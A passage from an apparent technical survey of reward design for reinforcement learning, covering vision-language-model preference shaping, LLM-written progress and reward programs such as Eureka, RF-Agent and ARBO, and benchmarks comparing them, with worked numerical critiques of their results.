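The first four tasks are from Meta-World, and the other three are from Franka Kitchen, a simulated kitchen full of distracting objects. The accuracies exclude answers of "no difference". Ovis2 has a strong bias towards the second image, while Qwen3-VL does not. The kitchen prompt also included extra instructions on how to judge the images, so the model may not be the only cause of this difference.

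This bias does less harm than it seems to, because the system draws pairs in random order and each image comes second about as often as first. If a model always answered "second", the network would learn roughly equal scores for all images, and the potential would be flat. The useful information comes from the cases where the model picks the first image. On window-open, Ovis2 did so only 639 times. It gave about 5,470 correct answers, compared with the 4,950 it would have given by always picking the second image, so roughly 580 of the 639 must have been right. That may explain how labels that were 54.7% accurate could still speed up learning. On drawer-open, the same calculation suggests that only about a third of the first-image answers were right.

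### The same judgements as a reward

VLM-PBRS builds on RL-VLM-F, a 2024 method that trains the same kind of preference model but uses its output directly as the reward. To compare the two fairly, Müller and Kudenko added the sparse base reward to RL-VLM-F's reward and used the same small models and prompt for both methods. The original RL-VLM-F uses a second question to extract each label, so its labels might be better than those in this comparison. The comparison still shows how using the same imperfect judgements as a reward differs from using them as a potential.

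Each method was run five times per task and measured by its discounted return on the sparse reward. On window-open and microwave, VLM-PBRS and RL-VLM-F improved on the sparse reward alone by similar amounts. On button-press, top-burner and light-switch, RL-VLM-F interfered with learning a good policy, while VLM-PBRS still helped, and on button-press it converged faster than an agent with a hand-designed dense reward. On drawer-open and door-open, where the labels were no better than a constant answer, VLM-PBRS did slightly better than the sparse reward alone and RL-VLM-F did worse.

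The comparison with the sparse reward is less reliable than the one with RL-VLM-F. Agents with only the sparse reward either found the goal by chance and then learned quickly, or never found it, so an average of five runs depends heavily on luck. The sparse baseline also had a replay buffer of a million steps, while the other two methods had buffers of 200,000.

Müller and Kudenko then replaced the vision-language model with a program that outputs the correct label but flips it with a chosen probability. They ran each setting 20 times on door-open. More accurate labels led to faster learning, with clear gains from 60% accuracy upwards. Below 50%, the potential steers the agent away from the goal, and agents tended to do worse than the sparse baseline at first. They still learned the task even when every label was wrong.

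More surprisingly, the agents eventually did better than the sparse baseline at every level of accuracy, including 0%. Part of the benefit in the main experiments may therefore not depend on the accuracy of the model's labels. Müller and Kudenko suggest that even misdirected exploration may be more efficient than none. A positive potential also gives the agent a small negative reward for every step it stays put, which could encourage it to try something else, and the smaller replay buffer might contribute too. The test supports the claim that wrong labels don't prevent learning, at least on this task, but the gain over the sparse reward doesn't cleanly measure how good the model's labels are.

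### Programs that measure progress

A language model can write the potential as a program, which needs no calls to the model during training. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o divides a robot task into subtasks such as "move to object" and "grasp object". It then writes one function that identifies the current subtask and another that rates progress on it from 0 to 1. The potential is the number of completed subtasks plus the progress on the current one, so an agent halfway through the third subtask has a potential of 2.5. The agent's reward is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) plus a bonus for success, and its policy network also receives an encoding of the current subtask's name.

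Zhang and colleagues tested this on Meta-World and on ManiSkill, another robot simulator, with five runs per task. On two long tasks, picking an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, their agents succeeded almost every time, while the competing methods had success rates below 15%. Some of the gain came from the subtask names, since agents without them learned more slowly.

They also trained agents with the progress score itself as the reward. The success rate rose at first and then fell, while the total reward kept increasing. The agents had learned to collect reward for partial progress instead of finishing the task, much as the agent in the corridor collected the plain bonus.

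Their appendix includes an example of a faulty program that GPT-4o wrote for a task in which the arm picks up an object and carries it to a target. To rate the approach, the program divides the gripper's distance from the object by the gripper's distance from the object's starting position. The two distances are equal until the object moves, so progress stays at 0. To rate the carrying, it divides the object's remaining distance to the target by the distance the object has moved, when it should divide by the object's initial distance from the target. If the object has risen 5 cm and has 30 cm to go, progress is 1 − 30/5 = −5 and the potential is −3, compared with about 1 before the lift. The potential can climb close to 3 as the object nears the target, but the program sets it to 1 when the task is complete.

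As a potential, this program would penalize both lifting and delivering the object, which could slow learning badly. It would be worse as a raw reward, because holding the object just short of the target would give more reward per step than delivering it. A person could spot these errors by reading the code, but couldn't spot such errors by reading the weights of a preference network.

Zhang and colleagues' invariance theorem doesn't require the potential to be zero at the end of an episode, and their progress score is not zero when a task ends. In a 500-step episode at γ = 0.99, a final potential of 3 adds only about 0.02 to the discounted return from the first step. A reasonable success bonus would outweigh that, but the effect grows quickly as episodes get shorter.

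ProgressCounts, the method in *Automated Rewards via LLM-Generated Progress Functions* (Sarukkai, Shacklett and colleagues, 2024), relies less on the exact values. It also has a language model write a program that rates progress on each subtask, using a small library of helper functions that a person prepares once for each family of tasks. The method divides the ratings into intervals and sorts states into bins by interval. The agent earns a bonus on top of the base reward each time it enters a bin. The bonus for the nth entry is proportional to 1/√n, so the 100th entry earns a tenth of the bonus for the first.

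On 20 tasks for a pair of simulated robot hands, ProgressCounts averaged a 59% success rate. According to Sarukkai and colleagues, this was 13% higher than with expert-written dense rewards and 4% higher than with Eureka. They tried four programs per task and kept the best resulting policy, while Eureka tried 80 reward functions. On a task where two hands throw and catch objects, one long training run with ProgressCounts reached 55% success, and none of the other methods succeeded. Using the progress ratings directly as a reward worked less well than counting visits.

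Because the method uses counts, it tolerates bad scaling. A program that rates progress ten times too high can still sort states into sensible bins. However, the agent gets the same bonus for visiting a rare bin whether it is advancing or retreating. This bonus is also not a potential difference, so the 1999 theorem doesn't cover it. The bonus shrinks with repeated visits, but it may still affect the policy when training stops.

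### Milestones for language agents

When the agent is itself a language model, its state is often a text record of instructions, actions and observations, with no coordinates from which a program could compute progress. For this case, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *World Potential Model*, have a model write a ladder of 4 to 10 intermediate milestones, with values between 0 and 1, from the task description and one successful expert run. In their example, finding a cup is worth 0.10, picking it up 0.25 and carrying it to the sink 0.40. During training, they use a second prompt to give the model the ladder and the agent's record. The model identifies the milestone the agent has reached, and the value of that milestone is the potential.

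This potential measures what the agent has achieved so far, so it can differ from V*, which measures what the agent can still achieve. For example, an agent that has carried the cup to the sink but has almost no steps left still has a potential of 0.40, even though it has little chance of success. Zhao and colleagues see measuring past progress as an advantage because the judgement doesn't depend on the agent's current policy.

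Seven models were tested on ALFWorld, which has household tasks in text form, and ScienceWorld, which has school-level science tasks. When asked which of two records showed more progress, the models were right 92.5% of the time on average, against 50% for guessing. Placing a record on the ladder was harder. Accuracy averaged 74.7%, against 15% to 20% for guessing, and ranged from 48% to 88% depending on the model and the environment.

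These figures may somewhat overstate how well the models do. For ALFWorld, Zhao and colleagues discarded pairs with nearly equal progress. They also defined progress by the number of steps an expert plan would still need, which is closer to what V* measures than to past achievement. On a sample of 100 pairs, they found this ordering always agreed with their own judgement of past progress.

They then used the potential to train three smaller language models. The baseline was GRPO, which has the model attempt each task several times and makes the actions in attempts with above-average outcomes more likely. The table gives success rates averaged over three training runs.

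| Model in training | ALFWorld, outcome only | ALFWorld, with potential | ScienceWorld, outcome only | ScienceWorld, with potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.9% | 60.5% | 51.6% | 55.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.7% | 72.1% | 66.4% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.4% | 53.6% | 43.0% | 46.1% |

The potential helped in all six cases, by 5.1 percentage points on average, but it is unclear how much of this gain came from the milestones. The new method gives each step its own credit, while the baseline gives every action in a run the same credit, and Zhao and colleagues did not test step-by-step credit without the potential. The new method also uses an expert run for each training task, which the baseline doesn't have. It needs much more computation too, because a 32-billion-parameter model has to judge up to 3,840 steps for each policy update.

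### Why ρ matters for the guarantee

The reward for each step in the World Potential Model has the standard form, the base reward plus γΦ(xₜ₊₁) − Φ(xₜ), where xₜ is the agent's record at step t. Zhao and colleagues add up these rewards using a discount factor of γρ per step instead of the usual γ, where ρ is between 0 and 1. The experiments use γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.95, so γρ is about 0.94.

To see the effect, consider the potential of the record k steps ahead. The step that reaches this record adds γ(γρ)ᵏ⁻¹ times its potential to the return. The next step subtracts (γρ)ᵏ times the same potential. What remains is

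γ(1 − ρ)(γρ)ᵏ⁻¹ Φ(xₜ₊ₖ).

When ρ = 1, this is zero and the potentials telescope as usual. When ρ is strictly between 0 and 1, part of each intermediate potential stays in the return, so the agent earns reward for spending time in states with high potential. When ρ = 0, only the change on the next step counts.

Zhao and colleagues intend a run that makes steady progress to earn more reward than one that ends in the same place after a long period without progress. They acknowledge that this is not the classical policy-invariant form of shaping.

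The change can reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose both take 30 steps, and success earns 10, as in the experiments. The cautious policy stays at a potential of 0.1 until its last step and succeeds 60% of the time. The hasty one jumps to 0.8 on its first step, stays there and succeeds only 40% of the time. As in the experiments, the final potential is 1 after a success and stays at its last value after a failure. Leaving out the starting potential, which is the same for both, the expected returns are:

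| | Cautious policy (60% success) | Hasty policy (40% success) |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = 1 | 4.96 | 3.64 |
| ρ = 0.95 | 1.19 | 1.38 |

With ρ = 0.95, training would favor the policy that fails more often. Measured success rates rose in the six test cases, so this effect didn't outweigh the benefits there, but the 1999 theorem no longer rules it out. A model that places records too high on the ladder could therefore affect which policy is best, not only how fast the agent learns.

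Setting ρ to 1 would remove the intermediate potentials but not fully restore the guarantee, because the final potential of a failed run is not zero. Zhao and colleagues tested only ρ = 0.95, so it is unknown whether the improvement depends on giving up policy invariance.

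## How do language models write reward code?

The progress functions in the last section only rate how far a task has come, and a fixed rule turns the rating into reward. A language model can also write the whole reward function as a program. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) combines this with trial and error. GPT-4 writes a batch of programs, a standard algorithm trains a policy with each one, and GPT-4 uses the results to write the next batch. Later systems built on Eureka, and most keep this loop but change the method for choosing what to try next.

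### The Eureka loop

The designer supplies a short description of the task, the source code of a simulated environment and a fitness function F, which scores how well a trained policy does the task. For example, F could be the share of attempts in which a robot hand catches an object. The learning algorithm uses a reward program R to train a policy A(R), and the system searches for the R with the highest F(A(R)). No formula gives this value, so the system has to train a policy to evaluate each program.

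One search runs as follows:

1. A script extracts the part of the source code that computes the agent's observations. This tells GPT-4 which variables exist, such as the position and rotation of an object, without showing it any existing reward.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs independently of one another. Each program returns the total reward and the separate value of every component.
3. PPO trains one policy from scratch with each program that runs, and F scores the policies.
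4. The system takes the best program of the batch and describes its training in text. The description lists the value of each component and of F at ten points during training, with the maximum, mean and minimum.
5. GPT-4 receives the program and this description, and writes 16 revised versions.

The search goes through five such batches, for a total of 80 programs. Ma and colleagues ran five searches for each task, or 400 programs, and kept the best program. They used Isaac Gym, a simulator that runs many copies of a task in parallel on graphics cards, so one search took less than a day on a machine with eight graphics cards.

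Writing many programs at once protects the search against code that crashes. If each of 16 programs had an 80% chance of crashing, all of them would crash only about 3% of the time. In every environment tested, at least one of the first 16 programs ran.

Ma and colleagues include the text description, which they call reward reflection, because F measures how well a policy did but doesn't explain why. In the prompt, they instruct GPT-4 to rescale, rewrite or drop any reward component that hardly changes during training, since the agent can't optimize it as written. If one component is much larger than the others, GPT-4 should reduce it to a similar scale.

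In one search, for example, a simulated humanoid had to run as fast as possible. Its speed reward was the exponential of its speed and rose from about 1 to 204 during training, while its posture reward stayed at about 3.3. GPT-4 then divided the speed by 5 before taking the exponential, which would reduce the 204 to about 2.9. It also rescaled the posture reward and added an energy penalty. The fitness score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

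GPT-4 receives only the best program from the latest batch. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *R²E* that if a batch is worse than the one before, GPT-4 revises the worse program next. The system still returns the best program it has found, but the search may have moved away from that program.

### Anatomy of a generated program

A short example comes from a task in which a robot hand turns an object to a target orientation. When the object is within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) of the target, a new target appears, and F counts consecutive successes. The best program of the first batch had a single component:

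d = |q · q_goal − 1| / 2

rotation reward = e^(−20d)

Here q and q_goal are quaternions, lists of four numbers that describe an orientation. Their dot product is 1 when they are equal, which makes d zero and the reward 1. The reward is 0.71 when the object is 30 degrees off and 0.05 when it is 90 degrees off. The factor of 20 sets how steeply the reward falls.

During training, the average rotation reward soon levelled off at a little over 0.3, while the number of successes kept rising, to about 9. This is less odd than it looks, because each success brings a new target and the reward drops again. GPT-4 kept the rotation term and added a second one, meant to steady the object:

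penalty = e^(−10(ω − 5)) if ω > 5, and 0 otherwise

total reward = rotation reward − penalty

where ω is the speed at which the object rotates. The fitness score rose from 9.29 to 10.43.

Both terms contain mistakes. The quaternions q and −q describe the same orientation, but their dot product is −1, so the program can give an object in exactly the right orientation a reward of almost zero. The penalty shrinks as the object's speed rises above the limit, from 1 just above it to 0.37 at a speed of 5.1 and almost 0 at 6, so an agent that has exceeded the limit gains by letting the object spin faster.

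The higher score shows that a faulty program can rank first. Eureka ranks programs by the policies they produce and doesn't require anyone to check that the code matches its comments. The score doesn't show that the penalty helped, because each score comes from a single training run.

### How Eureka compared with expert rewards

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Nine tasks came from Isaac Gym and 20 from Bi-DexHands, a benchmark for pairs of robot hands. They compared Eureka's rewards with the dense rewards that the researchers who designed the tasks had written, and with training directly on F, which is usually a sparse reward. To put different tasks on one scale, they used the human-normalized score

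(F_method − F_sparse) / |F_human − F_sparse|,

where the three terms are the fitness of policies trained with the method's reward, with F itself and with the expert reward. Training on F scores 0 and a better expert reward scores 1.

According to the paper's abstract, Eureka outperformed the experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalized improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, because it corresponds to 24 of 29 tasks, and Ma and colleagues report that Eureka did at least as well as the experts on 24 (all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed ones). They calculated the 52% after limiting each task's score to the range from 0 to 3. Without the limit, a few tasks would dominate the average. For example, one of Eureka's rewards for opening a cabinet scored 11.98.

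The comparison is biased in both directions. PPO's settings had been tuned for the expert rewards, which puts Eureka at a disadvantage. But Eureka picked its reward from 400 candidates using the same fitness function F that later scored it, and the experts may have cared about things that F leaves out, such as a natural gait. An independent benchmark, covered in the next section, gives a better idea of how well such rewards do in general.

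When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the fitness scores, without the component values, the average normalized score on the Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6%, with larger losses on the more complex robots. Two batches of 16 programs did better than a single batch of 32, so revision helped more than extra first attempts. Rewards written by the weaker GPT-3.5 performed worse than GPT-4's but still matched or exceeded the expert rewards on most Isaac Gym tasks.

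On the Isaac Gym tasks, most of the generated rewards correlated only weakly with the expert reward for the same steps, and the correlation was lower on harder tasks. One generated reward for turning an object had a correlation of −0.26 with the expert reward but a normalized score of 1.45.

Expert rewards were still useful as a starting point. On each task where Ma and colleagues started the search from the expert's program, the resulting reward did better than both the expert reward and ordinary Eureka. On a task where two hands pour water from a kettle into a bucket, the success rate rose from 11% with the expert reward to 91% with the revised one. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which variables matter but are worse at combining them into a reward.

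### Spinning a pen

Ma and colleagues demonstrated Eureka on a task without an expert reward, in which a simulated five-fingered hand spins a pen. They used a curriculum, training the hand on an easier task first. Eureka wrote a reward for turning the pen to random orientations. Once the hand had learned to do this, training continued with the same reward, but the targets followed a fixed sequence of orientations that make up one spin.

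The hand learned to spin the pen for many cycles in a row. A hand trained only on random orientations couldn't complete a single cycle, nor could one trained on the sequence from scratch. The result therefore needed both the generated reward and a person's decision to split the task in two.

### Templates, human feedback and real robots

In Language to Rewards, which Yu and colleagues published earlier in 2023, one language model fills in a template that describes the desired motion, and a second translates the description into calls to reward functions that people wrote in advance. For a running humanoid, the result could be as short as three settings: a torso height of 1.1, a speed of 3.6 and an angle to the target of 0.

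A template prevents many coding errors, but the reward can only contain terms that someone has foreseen. Ma and colleagues built their own version of Language to Rewards for their benchmark, with terms taken mostly from the expert rewards. It performed comparably on simple tasks such as balancing a pole, but much worse on complex ones. Its normalized score was 0 in all three settings for the humanoid. The comparison may be unfair, because Yu and colleagues designed the method for giving one robot many different instructions, with a template suited to that robot.

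Text2Reward, by Xie and colleagues, writes a dense reward as Python code. A person can then watch the trained agent and say what should change. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *MLREF* that relying on this feedback makes such methods harder to scale, whereas Eureka automated the whole loop.

DrEureka, a 2024 follow-up to Eureka, extends the loop to real robots. It adds domain randomization, which varies physical properties such as friction during simulated training. A policy that works in many slightly different simulations is more likely to work on a real robot, whose exact properties are unknown.

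### Populations and fitted numbers

Eureka's successors mostly try to get more out of each training run, because training takes far longer than writing code. REvolve (2025) keeps a population of reward programs instead of only the best one. It picks parents with high scores, and the language model either changes one parent or combines parts of two. A useful component can therefore survive even if its program isn't the best. In the original method, people compare the resulting behaviours, and a rating system like the one used in chess turns their choices into scores. A fully automatic version, which later comparisons use, takes the scores from the fitness function.

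R\*, also from 2025, handles the structure of a reward program separately from its numbers. The language model changes or recombines the program's components, and a second stage then adjusts the numbers to fit preferences between examples of behaviour. *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) rebuilt the method from its description. In that version, five language-model critics supply the preferences, and the Bradley-Terry model from the last section turns them into numbers.

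Suppose a reward is w₁ × approach + w₂ × grasp. One attempt scores 0.9 for approach and 0 for grasp, and another scores 0.5 and 0.6. If the critics prefer the second attempt, 0.5w₁ + 0.6w₂ should be greater than 0.9w₁, so w₂ should be more than two thirds of w₁. The system can learn this without training a policy for every pair of weights.

### Tree search

RF-Agent, which Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, published in February 2026, arranges all the programs in a tree, where the children of a program are its revisions. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games. To choose what to revise, the search starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the child with the highest value of

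(Q − Q_min) / (Q_max − Q_min) + λ( √(2 log(N_parent + 1) / N) + σ(v) ).

Q reflects the fitness of the child and its descendants, and N is the number of visits to the child. v is the language model's forecast of how likely the reward is to produce an expert-level policy, and σ rescales the children's forecasts to add up to 1. The weight λ shrinks during the search.

For example, suppose the parent has 12 visits, and one branch has a normalized Q of 0.8 after ten visits while another has 0.5 after two. Without the forecasts, their values at λ = 0.4 are 1.09 and 1.14, so the search chooses the less explored branch. At λ = 0.1, they are 0.87 and 0.66, so it chooses the one with the higher Q.

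The language model then revises the chosen program in one of five ways. It can change the structure, change only the numbers, borrow components from high-scoring programs elsewhere in the tree, use the branch's history to guide the revision, or write a deliberately different program.

Gao and colleagues compared RF-Agent with Eureka and the automatic version of REvolve on seven Isaac Gym tasks. Each method could try 80 programs, written by GPT-4o-mini in one set of searches and by GPT-4o in another. The table shows the average human-normalized scores, first as published and then recalculated without the cabinet-opening task.

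| Method | GPT-4o-mini, all tasks | GPT-4o-mini, without cabinet | GPT-4o, all tasks | GPT-4o, without cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.63 | 0.83 | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| REvolve | 0.67 | 0.88 | 2.03 | 1.11 |
| RF-Agent | 1.70 | 1.25 | 2.68 | 1.34 |

The cabinet task distorts the averages because the expert reward barely works on it. The success rate is 0.11 with the expert reward and 0.04 with the sparse one, so RF-Agent's rate of 0.79 with GPT-4o becomes a normalized score of almost 11. Unlike the averages for the original Eureka experiments, these are not capped at 3. REvolve's published average of 0.67 also doesn't match its scores on the individual tasks, which average about 1.06.

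RF-Agent still leads without the cabinet. Its advantage is larger with the weaker language model, perhaps because a careful search matters more when each attempt is worse.

Gao and colleagues raised the budget to 512 programs for ten Bi-DexHands tasks and used only GPT-4o-mini. On tasks such as stacking blocks and unscrewing a bottle cap, Eureka and REvolve reached less than half the expert success rate, while RF-Agent matched or slightly exceeded the expert rate. Simpler selection rules, such as always revising the best program, reduced performance on at least one of the three tasks tested. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that RF-Agent still needs a full training run for every program.

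### An agent that directs its own search

Tree search uses only part of the information from training runs. In a similar search with 128 programs on a task with a door, Li, Tan and Wang found that 79% of the programs never appeared in a later prompt. Most of these had low scores or crashed, but a failed program can still show what to avoid.

Their system, ARBO (September 2026), leaves the choice to a language-model agent. The agent works in a folder that contains every program tried so far, with its score, the training curve of each component and any error message. It searches this record with ordinary command-line tools, keeps notes on suspected problems, and writes the next batch of programs. It can't change the record or start a training run itself.

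One fixed rule remains, because an agent without guidance may keep refining its best program. The agent is prompted for new ideas in the first five rounds and for improvements to the best program after that. If 20 rounds pass without a new best, it is prompted for new ideas again for up to five rounds.

Li and colleagues compared ARBO with Eureka, REvolve, R\*, RF-Agent and ShinkaEvolve, a general system for evolving programs. All six used the language model MiniMax-M2.7. The budget was 72 programs for each walking task and 128 for every other task. On ten Bi-DexHands tasks, the results were:

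| Method | Average success rate | Tokens read per program | Tokens written per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARBO | 0.918 | 177,000 | 21,700 |
| Eureka | 0.792 | 3,900 | 3,500 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 0.741 | 19,200 | 7,700 |
| RF-Agent | 0.707 | 10,800 | 10,000 |
| REvolve | 0.655 | 3,900 | 3,500 |
| R\* | 0.640 | 3,400 | 6,100 |

ARBO had the highest success rate on seven of the ten tasks. Li and colleagues report a gain of 29.9% over the average of the other methods and 16% over Eureka, the strongest of them. ARBO's agent reads about 45 times as much text per program as Eureka's language model does. The extra reading may be worthwhile, since training a policy for one program took about an hour on average.

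Eureka came second in the comparison by Li and colleagues, ahead of three methods designed to improve on it, although RF-Agent had clearly beaten it in the tests by Gao and colleagues. The two comparisons used different language models and budgets. Li and colleagues also ran Eureka with batches of four instead of 16, which allowed 32 rounds of revision within the same budget. The ranking of these search methods evidently depends on such choices.

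Each method's success rate is the best from up to 128 training runs during its search. All the searches used a single random seed for training, so some of the differences between methods may be due to luck.

The size of ARBO's advantage varied across the other domains. On four traffic-light tasks, where delays give feedback at every step, all the methods ended with similar scores. On four walking tasks, ARBO led early, but the others later closed most of the gap. The largest difference was in running a small simulated power grid for four weeks at a time, where ARBO scored 192.8% above the average of the other methods. The policy trained with ARBO's best reward completed the most scenarios, the one trained with ShinkaEvolve's completed a few, and the others completed none. However, the search chose its rewards by their scores on the same 16 scenarios, so the result doesn't show how well the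 policy would perform on new ones.

On the power grid, an ordinary coding agent with the same budget but without ARBO's record of past programs and its schedule missed most of ARBO's gain. ARBO also lost most of the gain when its prompt didn't ask for new ideas. On every task tested, hiding the record hurt performance more than removing the agent's notes. The language model also matters, since an older one without step-by-step reasoning achieved almost no improvement.

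R²E, one of two other 2026 systems with a more selective memory, stores the five best programs found so far and gives the language model three jobs: inventing new terms, making cautious repairs and combining good programs. On six Isaac Gym tasks with 16 programs per round, Chang and colleagues report an average normalized score of 2.49, against 2.15 for RF-Agent and 1.46 for Eureka. The cabinet task inflates these averages too, and without it they fall to 1.36, 1.26 and 1.13.

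MLREF stores individual reward components instead of whole programs and builds each reward as a weighted sum of them. The weights depend partly on the language model's assessment and partly on how closely each component has tracked task performance during training. If every new version does much worse than the best so far, the system goes back to the previous set of components. Liu and colleagues report gains of 25.2% on locomotion tasks and 6.6% on manipulation tasks over strong baselines.

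### What happens to the base reward

In all these systems, the generated program normally replaces the base reward instead of adding a potential difference to it, so the 1999 theorem does not apply. The systems use the task score only to choose which program to keep. Chang and colleagues state that the learning algorithm neither observes nor optimizes this score. A policy that is optimal under the generated reward may therefore fail at the task.

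The program for turning an object illustrates this. A new target appears as soon as the object comes within 0.1 radians of the current one, and the reward then usually drops. An agent that held the object just outside this limit would earn about 0.99 per step, far more than the successful policy's average of a little over 0.3, but would never complete a turn. The best behaviour under the generated reward would therefore have a fitness of zero, and the program won because PPO didn't find that behaviour.

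The fitness function partly makes up for the missing guarantee by rejecting programs that visibly fail. But it tests only policies trained with one algorithm for one length of training. For their final results, Ma and colleagues also scored each training run by the best of ten checkpoints, so a policy that later got worse would keep its high score. Anyone who reuses the program with a stronger algorithm or a longer training run has to test it again. The program's output can also be turned into a potential, as a later section discusses.

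The test can't detect problems that F doesn't measure. For the running humanoid, F measured only forward speed, so Ma and colleagues tried a version in which a person watches the trained agent and describes the problem in everyday language. GPT-4 then writes one new program per round. The first agent moved in squat jumps, the second waddled like a duck and the third hopped on one leg. Further corrections followed, and 20 students then compared videos of the final agent and the agent that Eureka had trained for speed. A large majority preferred the one trained with human feedback, although it ran a little slower.

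## How good are rewards written by language models?

A policy can score well and still behave in unwanted ways, as with the running humanoid's gait. Judging a generated reward therefore means asking separately whether policies trained with it score well on the task, whether the method that found it beats simpler methods with the same resources, and whether the policies do what the designer meant.

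The same questions apply to rewards written by people. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) describes how experts replace a sparse task score with a dense reward, then adjust it by hand until an algorithm learns quickly and scores well. The paper's subtitle names two dangers: overfitting, where a reward works only with the algorithm and settings used to tune it, and invalid task specification, like the corridor bonus that made shuttling the best policy. The practice is common. For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), researchers behind eight publications described how they had designed their rewards, and all had used trial and error. Systems like Eureka automate this process, so they could overfit in the same way.

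### One benchmark for fourteen methods

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, published in October 2026 by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, introduces BIRD, a benchmark that removes most of the differences in language model, budget and code between earlier comparisons. BIRD represents each method as a short configuration file that lists how it writes, screens, trains, scores and selects reward programs. Methods that make the same choice run the same code, so differences in details such as tie-breaking can't affect the result. The researchers wrote configuration files for 14 published methods.

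The comparison covers six methods for writing rewards with language models: Eureka, REvolve, RF-Agent, R\*, CARD and RDA. CARD writes one program per round and trains a policy with it only if the program ranks stored successes above stored failures. RDA uses a vision-language model instead of the task score. The model splits the instruction into subtasks and rates video frames of each trained policy.

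The 21 tasks come from four suites of simulated robots. Ten are Meta-World tabletop tasks, and five are standard MuJoCo control tasks, such as hopping and swimming. Four are from Assistax, where a robot arm helps a person, such as by feeding them or scratching an itch. The last two are walking and crawling in HumanoidBench. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward. Each search trained 40 policies in five rounds of eight, except CARD's, which trained four. Within each suite, all methods used the same learning algorithm.

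Each task also comes with a reference reward, a dense reward written by the people who built the environment, which the language model never saw. The methods that use a score ranked their programs by success rate on Meta-World, and on the other suites by how much of the reference reward the trained policies earned.

### Do the rewards train policies that score well?

Some rewards written by language models train successful policies, while others from the same batch fail completely. In one Eureka batch of eight reward programs for pressing a button, the best resulting policy succeeded 89% of the time and the worst never succeeded. A search can discard the failures, but a designer who asks for a single program may get one of them.

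Wang, Tang and colleagues measured this risk on nine grid worlds and four continuous control tasks in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (May 2026). In the grid worlds, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a program that added bonuses to the sparse base reward, and PPO trained an agent for 3,000 episodes. A second version let the model revise the program up to three times. Before each revision, the system trained an agent for 500 episodes and gave the model the agent's results, along with warnings about likely faults. The table shows success rates for five of the grid worlds, averaged over ten runs.

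| Task | Base reward only | One generated program | With revisions | Bonuses written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door, 8 × 8 grid | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Key in a corridor of rooms | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Key and door, 5 × 5 grid | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Gap in a strip of lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| Four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

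Single programs helped most where the agent rarely succeeded without them. They made performance worse on the last three tasks, where the base reward alone gave better results. Success also varied widely between runs. On the 8 × 8 grid, the standard deviation of the single-program success rate was 47 percentage points, because most programs either worked well or hardly worked at all.

Wang and colleagues found two common faults in the failed programs. In the first, which they call reward flooding, small rewards on every step together outweigh the reward for finishing. One program for the 8 × 8 grid gave a reward of 0.02 for each step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, reaching the goal only about 5% of the time. If the goal is worth 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, an agent that reaches it in 20 forward steps has a return of 1.19, while one that could walk forward for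 ever would have a return of 2.

Another program gave the agent a reward of 0.01 for every step on which it held the key. If we leave out the program's other bonuses, finishing in 20 steps is worth 1.008 and holding the key forever is worth 1, so the agent has almost no reason to finish. Wang and colleagues point out that any repeated bonus can favor longer episodes. A one-time bonus, such as 0.25 for opening the door, doesn't accumulate but can still change which route is best.

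The language model's second common fault was to get details of the environment wrong. For example, it mixed up the numbers that stand for actions or used variables that didn't exist. These errors disappeared when the prompt fully described every action and variable.

A single training run may also be a poor measure of a program's quality. To test this, Wang and colleagues trained agents with every combination of five programs and five random seeds. The choice of program accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in results on the 8 × 8 grid, but only 7% on the MuJoCo hopping task (uncertainty range 0% to 63%). When a search ranks programs for such a task by one training run each, as Eureka does, much of the ranking may be due to luck.

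### When is a reward useful during training?

A reward may also suit one stage of training better than another. A dense reward for approaching a handle can help an agent early in training, while an agent that already reaches the handle may learn more from a reward for opening the door. *RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, April 2026) tests candidate rewards at the agent's current stage by copying the partly trained agent, training each copy briefly with a different reward, and comparing the copies' success on the task. It accepts the ranking only if the same reward wins in at least 75% of repeated tests and its lead is clearly above 0.01.

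They applied this to the cabinet-opening task, using three rewards written by people. After 500 training updates, no ranking met the standard, whether the copies trained for 50, 100, 200 or 400 further updates. At 1,000 updates, the two longest tests met it. Wu and colleagues conclude that rankings become informative once the agent is competent enough, but their later results are less consistent. At 1,500 updates, the top-ranked reward in the two shortest tests differed from that in the longest one, and at 2,000 updates none of the tests met the standard.

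They then trained agents on a dense reward for a short warm-up and switched to a reward closer to the task.

| Training schedule | Peak success score | Final success score |
|---|---|---|
| Later reward throughout | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| Later reward throughout, with extra training equal to the cost of the tests | 0.339 | 0.019 |
| Short warm-up, then switch | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| Warm-up twice as long, then switch | 0.233 | 0.089 |
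| Short warm-up, then switch with shaping | 0.314 | 0.036 |

In the last row, the agent's value estimates from before the switch served as a potential to smooth the change of reward. This worked worse than an abrupt switch, perhaps because a partly trained agent had learned the estimates under a different reward.

Each row averages only eight runs, which varied widely. The difference in peak score between the short warm-up and no warm-up was not significant (p = 0.305). The warm-up raised the peak from 0.145 to 0.207 with one set of rewards written by a language model, and from 0.211 to 0.639 with another. When Wu and colleagues chose a schedule on some runs and tested it on others, they chose the warm-up for only one of the two sets. On a ball-balancing task whose reward was already dense, every schedule reached the maximum.

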